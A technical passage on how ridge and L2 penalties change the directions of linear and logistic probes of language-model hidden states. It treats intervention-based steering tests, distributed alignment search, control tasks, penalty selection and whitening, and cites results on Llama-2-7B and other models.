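This is the ridge filter in statistical terms. The singular value of the data along $v$ is $s = \sigma_v\sqrt{n}$, so the filter factor $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ becomes $\sigma_v^2/(\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n)$.

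Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target is still not exactly zero, because it is an average of $n$ random products, and its typical size is $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the probe divides this by $\sigma_v^2$ and gives the direction a weight of about

$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}}$$

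Without ridge regularization, a useless direction gets a larger weight the less the data vary along it. Ridge keeps the divisor in the formula for that weight from falling below $\lambda/n$, so the weight shrinks towards zero as the variation decreases.

Some numbers show how lopsided this becomes. Let $n = 8{,}000$, $\lambda = 10^4$ and $\sigma_f = 1$, so that $\lambda/n = 1.25$, and compare a quiet noise direction with a direction that really carries the target:

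| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |
| Real | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.095 |

The noise direction hardly affects the unpenalized probe's predictions, since a weight of 1.12 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves them by about 0.01. But if these were the only two directions, the probe vector would lie within 7° of the noise direction. Copying the coordinate along this vector from one hidden state to another would move the real coordinate only about 1.2% of the way to its new value, while using the ridge probe would move it almost all the way. More data would help slowly, because the noise weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it to the size of the real weight would take 80 times as many examples, or 640,000.

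Statisticians have known since 1970 that least squares is unstable along low-variance directions. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described misleading decoder weights in brain imaging. Emneby and colleagues add a causal test, which is possible because researchers can edit a network's states.

As $\lambda$ grows very large, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets a weight near zero even if its variance is high.

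### Two networks and a causal reference

The first test used a transformer with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had trained it on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that emits tokens according to a hidden state that changes at random. The process has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own token with probability 0.85. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict optimally by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updating it by Bayes' rule after every token. These beliefs form a fractal pattern in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered the pattern from the transformer's final hidden states by unpenalized regression, but noted that they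 had not tested whether the network used these representations to update beliefs.

This process suits an intervention test because the correct belief and the correct prediction are both known exactly. Emneby and colleagues listed all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighted them by probability, and fitted probes to the state at the final normalization step. To change the belief by $\delta f$, they added

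$$\Delta a = (W^T)^{+}\,\delta f$$

where $W$ holds the probe's weights. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest edit that changes the probe's reading by the desired amount. They then measured the squared difference between the network's next-token probabilities and those that the new belief implies, averaged over 496 target beliefs and three starting points. This is the intervention loss.

The second test used birth years in Llama-2-7B. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions in Llama 2 that change the year a model states. In the 13-billion-parameter version, edits of increasing strength changed the stated birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. They found these directions with partial least squares, which regularizes without an explicit penalty by using only a few components,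 built from their covariance with the target. Since a usable direction exists, a probe that fails to steer the model has probably missed it.

Emneby and colleagues took 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and completed the prompt "{name} was born in 19" for each. They probed the 4,096-number residual stream at the last token of the name, at layer 8, which they chose because interventions worked best there. The next token gives the decade, and they averaged the ten possible digits by probability to get an expected decade. An intervention takes a base person and a source person and replaces the base state's component along the unit vector $v$ with the source's:

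$$\Delta a = (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The intervention loss is the squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the source's true decade.

They compared the probes with a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS rotates the hidden state onto new axes, copies some coordinates from a source input to a base input, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the output what it should be if the variable had the source's value. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces where the swaps gave the expected answer up to 100%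 of the time. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't use decodability, so it is a useful reference here, though a fallible one. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained random networks that performed at chance, and it could partly steer even these when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

### What the penalty changed

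Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of $\lambda$ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. In the table, probe loss is the squared error in predicting the variable, and the angle is measured from the DAS direction. For the small network, where beliefs have two degrees of freedom, this angle is the larger of the two angles between planes.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
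|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalized | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, $\lambda = 10^4$ | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

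In Llama, intervening with the unpenalized probe gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Yet this probe explains 93% of the variance in birth year in the data used for fitting, while the DAS direction, which steers best, explains only 31%.

As the ridge penalty $\lambda$ increased, the probe loss rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. In Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction up to the best $\lambda$ and away from it afterwards. In the small network, the ridge direction didn't turn away, although steering got worse. A likely reason is that the edits became too large. Ridge shrinks the weights in $W$, and the pseudoinverse of a smaller $W$ produces a larger edit, so too strong a penalty can overshoot even in a good plane. This problem doesn't arise in Llama, where the source person's state sets the size of the edit.

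The agreement between ridge and DAS is the most informative result because the two methods optimize different objectives. The dozen ridge directions were fit without intervention data, which was used only to choose one of them. High variance alone doesn't explain the agreement either. The largest principal component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction, yet the ridge direction overlaps little with that component.

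Emneby and colleagues swapped each principal component separately and recorded the change in output. Most of the unpenalized probe's squared weight was on components with almost no effect. Such components could still have an effect in combination, so the team also ran DAS within the span of the 100 most heavily weighted components in Llama and found no effective direction there. Those 100 hold only 34.8% of the squared weight, so the rest remains untested in combination. In the small network, the same check covered over 99.9% of the squared weight.

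The halved loss in Llama is weaker evidence of control than it sounds. If the pairs are random and the model knows everyone's decade, the expected squared error without an edit is twice the variance of the decades. An edit that merely destroyed the information about the person, so that the model always gave the average decade, would halve that error, leaving only the variance. Emneby and colleagues plot actual against expected shifts for 400 pairs, but destroying the information would also produce an upward slope there, of about one half. Plotting the output against the source's decade alone would distinguish control from destroyed information.

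Earlier results make it unlikely that the edits are purely destructive. In the same 7-billion-parameter model, Heinzerling and Inui found that the strength of an edit correlated with the number the model then gave, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 across several numeric properties. But the edits also shifted properties they were not meant to change, with an average correlation of 0.53. A "birth-year" direction in this model may partly represent numeric size in general, and an intervention loss that scores only the decade would not reveal that.

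### Why held-out accuracy caught only one of the probes

Researchers usually guard against a badly fitted probe by testing it on examples left out of the fitting. With an 80/20 split in Llama, the unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the people used for fitting to 0.38 on the held-out people. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so anyone comparing the two on held-out data would have chosen ridge.

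Sampling noise alone would cause a jump of about this size. The split leaves 6,400 training examples for 4,096 weights, so the ratio of weights to examples is $\gamma = 0.64$. In the standard theory of least squares with random inputs, the training error is about $\sigma^2(1-\gamma)$ and the error on new examples is about $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part of the target that no linear probe can predict. The error on new examples should therefore be $1/0.36^2 \approx 7.7$ times the training error, and the actual ratio is 7.6. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when there are fewer weights than examples, the excess error comes entirely from variance and grows without limit as the number of weights approaches the number of examples.

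The same theory suggests that held-out accuracy would stop helping if there were enough people. The training errors, 0.05 from 6,400 people and 0.067 from all 8,000, both imply that $\sigma^2$ is about 0.14. With unlimited data, an unpenalized probe's held-out loss would approach $\sigma^2$, which is half the chosen ridge probe's loss. It is unknown whether the unpenalized probe would also steer. More data removes accidental covariance, but a quiet direction with a small, genuine covariance keeps its large weight.

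The small network is already in that position, with only 64 weights for thousands of sequences and exact labels. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe's loss was 0.00043, less than a tenth of ridge's 0.0049, but it still couldn't steer. Any covariance between its quiet directions and the belief also appears in sequences that the probe has not seen. The main experiment has no unseen sequences, because its data include every one. Rosset (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proves that least squares has higher bias and variance at newly drawn inputs than at the inputs used for fitting, but an exhaustive data set leaves no new inputs on which to measure this difference.

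Emneby and colleagues do not establish where this covariance comes from. The network's last step suggests an answer, though this is only an inference. If the probed state is the output of the final normalization, only the unembedding follows it. The prediction then depends on three logits, one per token, and adding a constant to all three does not change the softmax output, so only two of the state's 64 directions can affect the prediction. The predicted probabilities determine the belief exactly, but they are a nonlinear function of the logits, so a linear probe restricted to those two directions would recover a slightly warped triangle. The other 62 directions may contain small traces that let a probe correct the warp. This would explain why the unpenalized probe reconstructs the triangle almost perfectly while the ridge and DAS reconstructions are visibly distorted.

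### A direction that may be rounding error

In the small network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. This direction may be only rounding error, though this is an inference from how normalization works.

The network's layer normalization first subtracts the average of a state's numbers from each of them. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) proves that the result is always perpendicular to the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The later rescaling and shifting tilt and move the flat surface on which these results lie, but don't add a dimension, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains. In exact arithmetic, the 64-number states therefore vary in at most 63 directions, and the variance along the remaining one is zero. A computed variance of $10^{-18}$ means a standard deviation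 of $10^{-9}$, while neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. If the states were in single precision, the usual format, they could hardly have carried a real signal that small.

Whether a numerical cutoff would remove the direction depends on the numerical precision. For 9,840 rows, the default relative cutoff in NumPy's least-squares routine is about $10^{-3}$ in single precision and $2 \times 10^{-12}$ in double. The suspicious direction is somewhere around $10^{-10}$ on the same scale, so it would be removed in single precision. If someone converted the same states to double precision before the fit, the direction would be kept, and the fit would include rounding errors from the earlier format. Emneby and colleagues don't report the solver or the precision.

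Removing this one direction would probably not make the probe steer well. The weights on different principal components don't depend on each other, so the others would not change. Seven components hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found nothing effective among them. Without this direction, the other six would still hold about 99% of the remaining squared weight. The single-precision cutoff could help more, since the average variance over that remaining weight is only about $10^{-7}$, which is also below the cutoff. An "unpenalized" probe might then steer tolerably well because of a default truncation.

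### Interventions can mislead too

All of this relies on interventions to separate good directions from bad ones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ using three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

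Now swap in the value from another input $x'$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit altogether. The hidden values become

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right)$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$, as if the edit had changed the stored input. The first unit differs between the inputs but does nothing, and the second could do something but normally never varies. The direction combines the two and passes the test.

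Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, in sentences where the model must choose between two names. They applied DAS to the inner activations of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. Swapping activations along the direction DAS found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. The effect fell to 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, leaving out a similar part reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5% (above 100%, the preference reverses on average). They argue that the residual stream is safer because every update at a position passes through it.

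Emneby and colleagues reply that they designed their experiments to limit this risk. In the small network they asked only for possible beliefs, and in Llama they copied values that the source person's state actually had. This only partly addresses the risk, because their swap has the same form as the one in the three-unit example. The copied value there is just as natural, but combining it with the rest of the base state sets the second unit to a value it never normally takes.

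Their choice of the residual stream is better protection, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its interventions partly on this ground. The protection is incomplete for Llama, since later tokens can also read the name's hidden states from the layers before layer 8. In the small network, if 62 of the 64 directions can't affect the output, a plane could easily mix effective and disconnected directions. This might be how two planes 28.9° apart can steer almost equally well. It would be easy to check by removing from each plane whatever doesn't affect the unembedding's output and repeating the interventions.

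The objection applies mainly to the successes of ridge and DAS. An edit that leaves the output unchanged has not activated a hidden pathway, so the finding that the unpenalized probes failed still holds.

Some of the researchers behind DAS reject the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that in the three-unit network even the third unit, which carries the signal, loses 80% of its effect when one removes the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, so the test can reject a correct explanation. They regard such cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. They also criticize one of the original experiments, on factual recall, for learning a direction from a single pair of facts and testing it on that same pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing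 on separate ones. By that standard, the DAS result in Llama also needs confirmation, because Emneby and colleagues trained a direction with 4,096 numbers and report no held-out intervention loss for it.

### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues recommend sweeping $\lambda$ and keeping the value with the lowest intervention loss. They also report that minimum as the ridge probe's performance, so the reported figure is somewhat optimistic. With only a dozen candidate values, the bias is unlikely to account for much of the drop from 13.7 to 7.07, but choosing $\lambda$ on one set of pairs of people and reporting the loss on another would settle the question.

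It would be more useful to compare against a probe whose $\lambda$ is chosen by cross-validation, as most researchers who use ridge already do, but the experiments don show how well such a probe would steer. In the small network it would probably fail, since the unpenalized probe has higher held-out accuracy there than the one that steers. In Llama, cross-validation would certainly pick some penalty, and the resulting probe might steer nearly as well as the one chosen by intervention. Whether choosing $\lambda$ by intervention is worth the extra work in language models depends on how much better the resulting probe steers.

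Intervention also requires knowing what the output should become. This is easy for a birth decade, but a variable such as the model's confidence in a plan may have no agreed correct output. Low variance along the probe's direction is a warning sign that can be checked without any edits. In Llama, the variance was about 180 times smaller for the unpenalized probe than for the chosen ridge probe, and in the small network it was over 400 million times smaller. The variance can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because it keeps rising with the penalty after steering starts to get worse.

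*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies a generative model of molecules, reaches the opposite conclusion about which probe to use for steering. It takes its steering directions from unpenalized regression, on the grounds that they are cleaner, and treats ridge as a tool for prediction. Ridge improved prediction without changing which chemical properties appeared steerable. The two conclusions are compatible if the model's latent space has few directions with near-zero variance, because the ridge penalty then has little to suppress. The variances of the latent space's principal components would show whether this is so.

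The evidence from language models so far comes from one variable in Llama-2-7B, with fewer than two examples per probe weight. The derivation also applies only to least-squares probes for continuous targets. Most probes sort hidden states into classes, usually by logistic regression, whose weights have no such simple formula. RAPTOR, a 2026 method for such probes, also tries a range of penalty strengths but selects one by validation accuracy.

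## Classification probes: when the penalty matters and when it does not

When a probe sorts hidden states into two classes, such as true and false statements, its direction can be derived algebraically at either end of the penalty's range. As the penalty varies between those ends, the direction can turn by almost 90 degrees while accuracy barely changes.

### The logistic probe and the setting C

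A logistic probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$ and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, fitting the probe means minimizing

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{1}{2C}\|w\|^2$$

The second term is the L2 penalty, the same squared length that ridge uses. $C$ is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller $C$ means more regularization. scikit-learn, a Python library widely used for probing, sets $C = 1$ by default.

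Without the penalty, there is often no solution. If some plane separates the training classes perfectly, doubling $w$ and $b$ lowers the loss on every example, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. The problem therefore fails Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists. Perfect separation is the normal case for language models. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. Any finite $C$ restores a single solution. As $C$ grows, the probe's direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the separated classes.

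The same $C$ can give a strong penalty in one network and a weak one in another. If all activations become 10 times larger, weights a tenth as large make the same predictions and incur a hundredth of the penalty. $C = 1$ on the larger activations is therefore equivalent to $C = 100$ on the original ones. The number of examples matters too, because the loss is a sum over examples and the penalty is not.

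Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) studied networks that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One of these networks, BIOT, produced features 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones. At equal $C$, the penalty on a logistic probe would be about 12 to 120 times weaker for the random network.

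Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes most of this problem. But when coordinates are correlated, some combinations of them can still vary very little.

### From the difference of means to the linear discriminant

Ridge regression on the labels $+1$ and $-1$ shows what the penalty does to the direction. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes. With centred hidden states and labels, the ridge solution is $(H^TH + \lambda I)^{-1}H^Ty$. Here $H^Ty$ is a multiple of $\delta$, and $H^TH/n$ equals $\Sigma + c\,\delta\delta^T$ for a constant $c$ that depends on the class sizes. Writing $M = \Sigma + (\lambda/n) I$,

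$$(M + c\,\delta\delta^T)\,M^{-1}\delta = (1 + c\,\delta^T M^{-1}\delta)\,\delta$$

The bracket on the right is a number, so the extra term $c\,\delta\delta^T$ changes the length of the solution and not its direction. The probe points along

$$w \propto \left(\Sigma + \frac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\delta$$

If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the probe's direction approaches $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. This is the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ dominates $\Sigma$ and the probe's direction approaches that of $\delta$. A logistic probe has the same limit under a strong penalty. The penalty keeps its weights close to zero, so it predicts nearly the same probability for every example, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives weights approximately proportional to $\delta$.

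The difference of means is the most heavily regularized probe in the family. Researchers often use it on its own and call it unregularized because its formula contains no penalty.

Suppose two classes of equal size follow normal distributions and differ along two independent directions. Along the high-variance direction, the class means are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 2. Along the low-variance direction, the gap between the means and the standard deviation of each class are both 0.02.

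| $\lambda/n$ | Loud weight | Quiet weight | Angle to difference of means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 88.6° | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 1.92 | 62.3° | 84.4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.1° | 84.1% |
| Towards infinity | proportional to 4 | proportional to 0.02 | 0° | 84.1% |

The probe's direction turns by almost 90° and its accuracy changes by 2.7 percentage points. As with regression probes, editing a hidden state along the unpenalized direction would barely move it along the loud direction.

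The quiet gap in this example is real, so the unpenalized probe is slightly more accurate. When the gap arises by chance in a small sample, a weak penalty also lowers accuracy.

### Control tasks

Before researchers used probe directions for steering, they worried about whether a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. Only memorizing words can solve this control task. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and measured how it changed when they restricted the probe:

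| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which switches off random inputs or units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not improve the nonlinear probe's selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 or 45 (the paper gives both figures) raised selectivity by 12 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, while early stopping had little effect on that task.

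The L2 penalty mattered more when the probe had to find which word another word depends on. It raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5. For the bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe in this task, the penalty raised selectivity only from 6.6 to 7.9. Dropout raised it to 16.7, although the paper states that its chosen settings beat dropout in all cases.

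Later work questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because the best model for one is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore mean that word identity is easy to read from the hidden states rather than that the probe is too flexible.

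Researchers still use such controls, and the choice of penalty affects them too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits each control probe with the penalty chosen for the matching real probe. Both probes then have the same penalty, but it may not suit the control probe's labels, which may make selectivity somewhat too high.

### Choosing the penalty by Bayesian evidence

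Control tasks can show that a probe is too flexible, but not how much to restrict it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a measure that doesn't require tuning that restriction. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a closely related measure that sets the penalty automatically.

They treat the L2 penalty as a prior belief about the weights, namely a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1/C$. The evidence for a penalty is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

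$$p(y \mid H, \lambda) = \int p(y \mid H, w)\; p(w \mid \lambda)\, dw$$

Immer and colleagues integrate over the probe's outputs instead of its weights, so the method also covers probes without explicit weights. For each set of hidden states, they pick the penalty with the highest evidence.

For a logistic probe, the integral has no exact solution. The standard approximation, due to Laplace, treats the integrand as a bell curve around the best weights $w^*$ and gives

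$$\log p(y \mid H, \lambda) \approx \log p(y \mid H, w^*) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 - \varphi_i)$$

Here $\varphi_i = a_i/(a_i + \lambda)$ is the ridge filter factor with $s_i^2$ replaced by $a_i$, the curvature of the loss along direction $i$. A direction with a filter factor of 0.99 lowers the log evidence by 2.3, and one with a factor of 0.01 lowers it by 0.005. A weak penalty brings many factors close to 1, so it gives higher evidence than a stronger penalty only if the improvement in fit along those directions outweighs the reductions in log evidence.

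Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks. They found that even a linear probe can be too complex for some tasks and overfit, so linear probes still need a penalty. Earlier studies had sometimes found random hidden states as good as trained ones, which Immer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When they chose the penalty by model evidence, random states never outperformed trained ones.

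The method needs no held-out data, and it adjusts $\lambda$ to compensate if all activations grow by the same factor. But the evidence measures only how well hidden states predict labels, so, like validation accuracy, it can favour a low-variance direction that the network never uses.

### How much accuracy the default costs

Gao and colleagues measured how much worse probes perform when $C$ is left at 1. They fitted logistic probes to standardized hidden states from every layer of six language models, on six two-class datasets. Their method, RAPTOR, tries 100 penalties, equivalent to values of $C$ from $10^{-4}$ to 100, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, choosing the strongest if several tie.

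Tuning raised test accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on average over layers, and by 3.08 points at the best layer. The average hides a large difference between datasets. At the best layer, the means over the six models are:

| Dataset | $C = 1$ | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false statements) | 99.4 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 91.7 | 92.7 | 1.0 |
| STSA (sentiment) | 92.9 | 94.2 | 1.3 |
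| CounterFact (factual claims) | 80.0 | 84.3 | 4.2 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.2 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Common | 67.1 | 73.4 | 6.3 |

The penalty makes no difference when the classes are far apart and many directions separate them. It matters most on datasets where even the tuned probe makes many mistakes. On these datasets, a weakly penalized probe with thousands of weights can still fit every training label, including those that follow no general pattern. Anyone who tests the default penalty on an easy dataset such as Cities will conclude that tuning is unnecessary.

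### A penalty blamed without a test

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (September 2026) reported a case where the penalty seemed to do harm. They trained probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. The training questions were written in a textbook style, and the test questions in that style and three others. The hardest style was the clinical note, which uses abbreviations and sentence fragments.

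On clinical notes, the difference of means beat logistic regression in all four models, by 0.070 AUROC on average. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Across all four styles, the two methods scored almost the same (0.724 and 0.721), but this evaluation included some questions from the training set. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the L2 penalty gives too much weight to the textbook style and hurts generalization.

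The logistic probes used $C = 1$, so the comparison doesn't test this explanation. The algebra is also evidence against it. Under a very strong penalty, logistic regression becomes the difference of means, so if the difference of means does better on clinical notes, the logistic probe more likely had too little regularization than too much.

Other details fit this reading. The probes had 2,304 to 4,096 weights but only 800 training statements, so a plane could almost always separate the classes perfectly. In several conditions, nearly all predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as happens when weights are large. When the researchers took hidden states from the first token of the answer, logistic regression was 0.072 ahead on the textbook style but 0.118 behind on clinical notes, which is how a probe would behave if it had fitted peculiarities of its training data.

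Sweeping $C$ would settle the matter. If Mishra and colleagues are right, raising $C$ should improve the results on clinical notes. If the penalty was too weak, lowering $C$ should make the logistic probe perform as well as the difference of means. A penalty chosen on textbook questions alone might still be too weak for the notes, because the validation data would share the training data's peculiarities.

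### When the best penalty is at the edge of the grid

A sweep can find the best penalty only if its range includes it. Johny and Sankoorikal tried seven values of $C$ for their logistic probes, from $10^{-4}$ to 100, and chose among them by AUROC on validation patients. Of the 120 selected probes, 45 were at an edge of this range, 39 of them at the strongest penalty. They did not widen the grid. They checked that every fit had converged, but this does not show whether a better $C$ lies outside the range.

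The 39 probes don't necessarily need a stronger penalty. Once the penalty is strong enough, increasing it further hardly changes the probe's direction, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Several small values of $C$ can therefore tie, and the selection rule breaks ties in favor of the smallest.

As $C$ shrinks toward zero, the probe's direction approaches the difference of class means, which takes little compute to test. If the difference of means scores no better on validation data than the probe at $C = 10^{-4}$, extending the grid to smaller values would probably gain little. A support vector machine with almost no tolerance for training errors provides the same check for larger values of $C$, provided the classes are separable.

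### Rankings of networks and layers

A poor choice of penalty would do little harm to comparisons if it lowered every score equally, but it doesn't. In the results of Gao and colleagues for hate speech, the default reverses the order of three Qwen models:

| Model | $C = 1$ | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 68.3 | 75.9 |

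Hate speech seems harder to read from larger models with the default $C$, but easier once $C$ is tuned. This is probably because larger models have longer hidden states, so the probe has more weights to fit on the same number of examples and can overfit more at the same $C$.

The distortion was even larger in the seizure networks, where the penalty was implicit. Johny and Sankoorikal first trained a linear probe for ten passes through the data. On one test set, BIOT scored 55.0 with pretrained weights and 90.1 with random ones (AUROC times 100). The pretrained features were much smaller, so the probe needed larger weights than it could reach in ten passes. Standardizing the features changed the scores to 79.1 and 88.4, and logistic regression on standardized features gave 84.0 and 89.1, reducing the original 35-point gap to 5. The remaining gap may be weak evidence about pretraining, since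 the test set came from only two patients.

The evidence is less direct for layers of one network. Their hidden states all have the same number of dimensions, which removes one source of distortion. But activations usually grow larger with depth, so a fixed $C$ on raw activations penalizes later layers less. In RAPTOR's standardized setting, tuning helped the average layer about 0.4 points more than the best one, so the default somewhat exaggerated the differences between layers. That is enough to reorder layers with nearly equal scores. Hewitt and Liang found such a close case in ELMo, where the first layer led in accuracy by 97.2 to 96.6 but the second led in selectivity by 31.4 to 26.0. They used the same probe settings for both, so the reversal comes from the measure and not from the penalty.

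### Directions

The penalty affects a probe's direction more than its other outputs, as the two-direction example suggests. To measure the direction's stability, Gao and colleagues refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.81 (an angle of about 36°) with a fixed penalty and 0.90 (about 26°) with a tuned one. Any two of these runs share about 80% of their examples, so directions from separate datasets would differ more.

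The difference of means was even more stable, but tuned probes were 4 percentage points more accurate at the best layer. Stability alone is therefore a poor criterion for choosing $\lambda$, since it favours the strongest penalty whether or not the resulting direction is good.

It is still unclear whether tuning also produces better steering. Gao and colleagues report that 100% of their edits succeeded, but they counted an edit as successful if the probe's own probability reached a target, and they used that same probe to calculate how large each edit had to be to reach it. They also had a language model judge the generated text, which does test the direction, but there they compared RAPTOR with another method for finding concept directions, not with the same logistic probe at $C = 1$.

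## Whitening: dividing by a covariance that is poorly known

The linear discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ divides by a covariance matrix. Whitening does something similar before anyone fits a probe. It rescales hidden states so that they have variance one in every direction:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state. The variance along each principal component is an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, and whitening divides by its square root, so it shrinks high-variance directions and stretches low-variance ones. (A difference of means taken on whitened data is the linear discriminant in the original coordinates.)

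Researchers can only estimate the covariance from a sample. The smallest eigenvalues of that estimate tend to be much too small, and whitening stretches the corresponding directions the most.

### A sample eigenvalue 67 times too small

Suppose two independent coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, so both true eigenvalues are 1. Three draws happen to be $(1, 0.9)$, $(-1, -1.1)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. Their sample covariance is

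$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 2.015 and 0.015. This is not a freak sample. With three draws from a normal distribution, a correlation at least this strong in either direction occurs about one time in nine.

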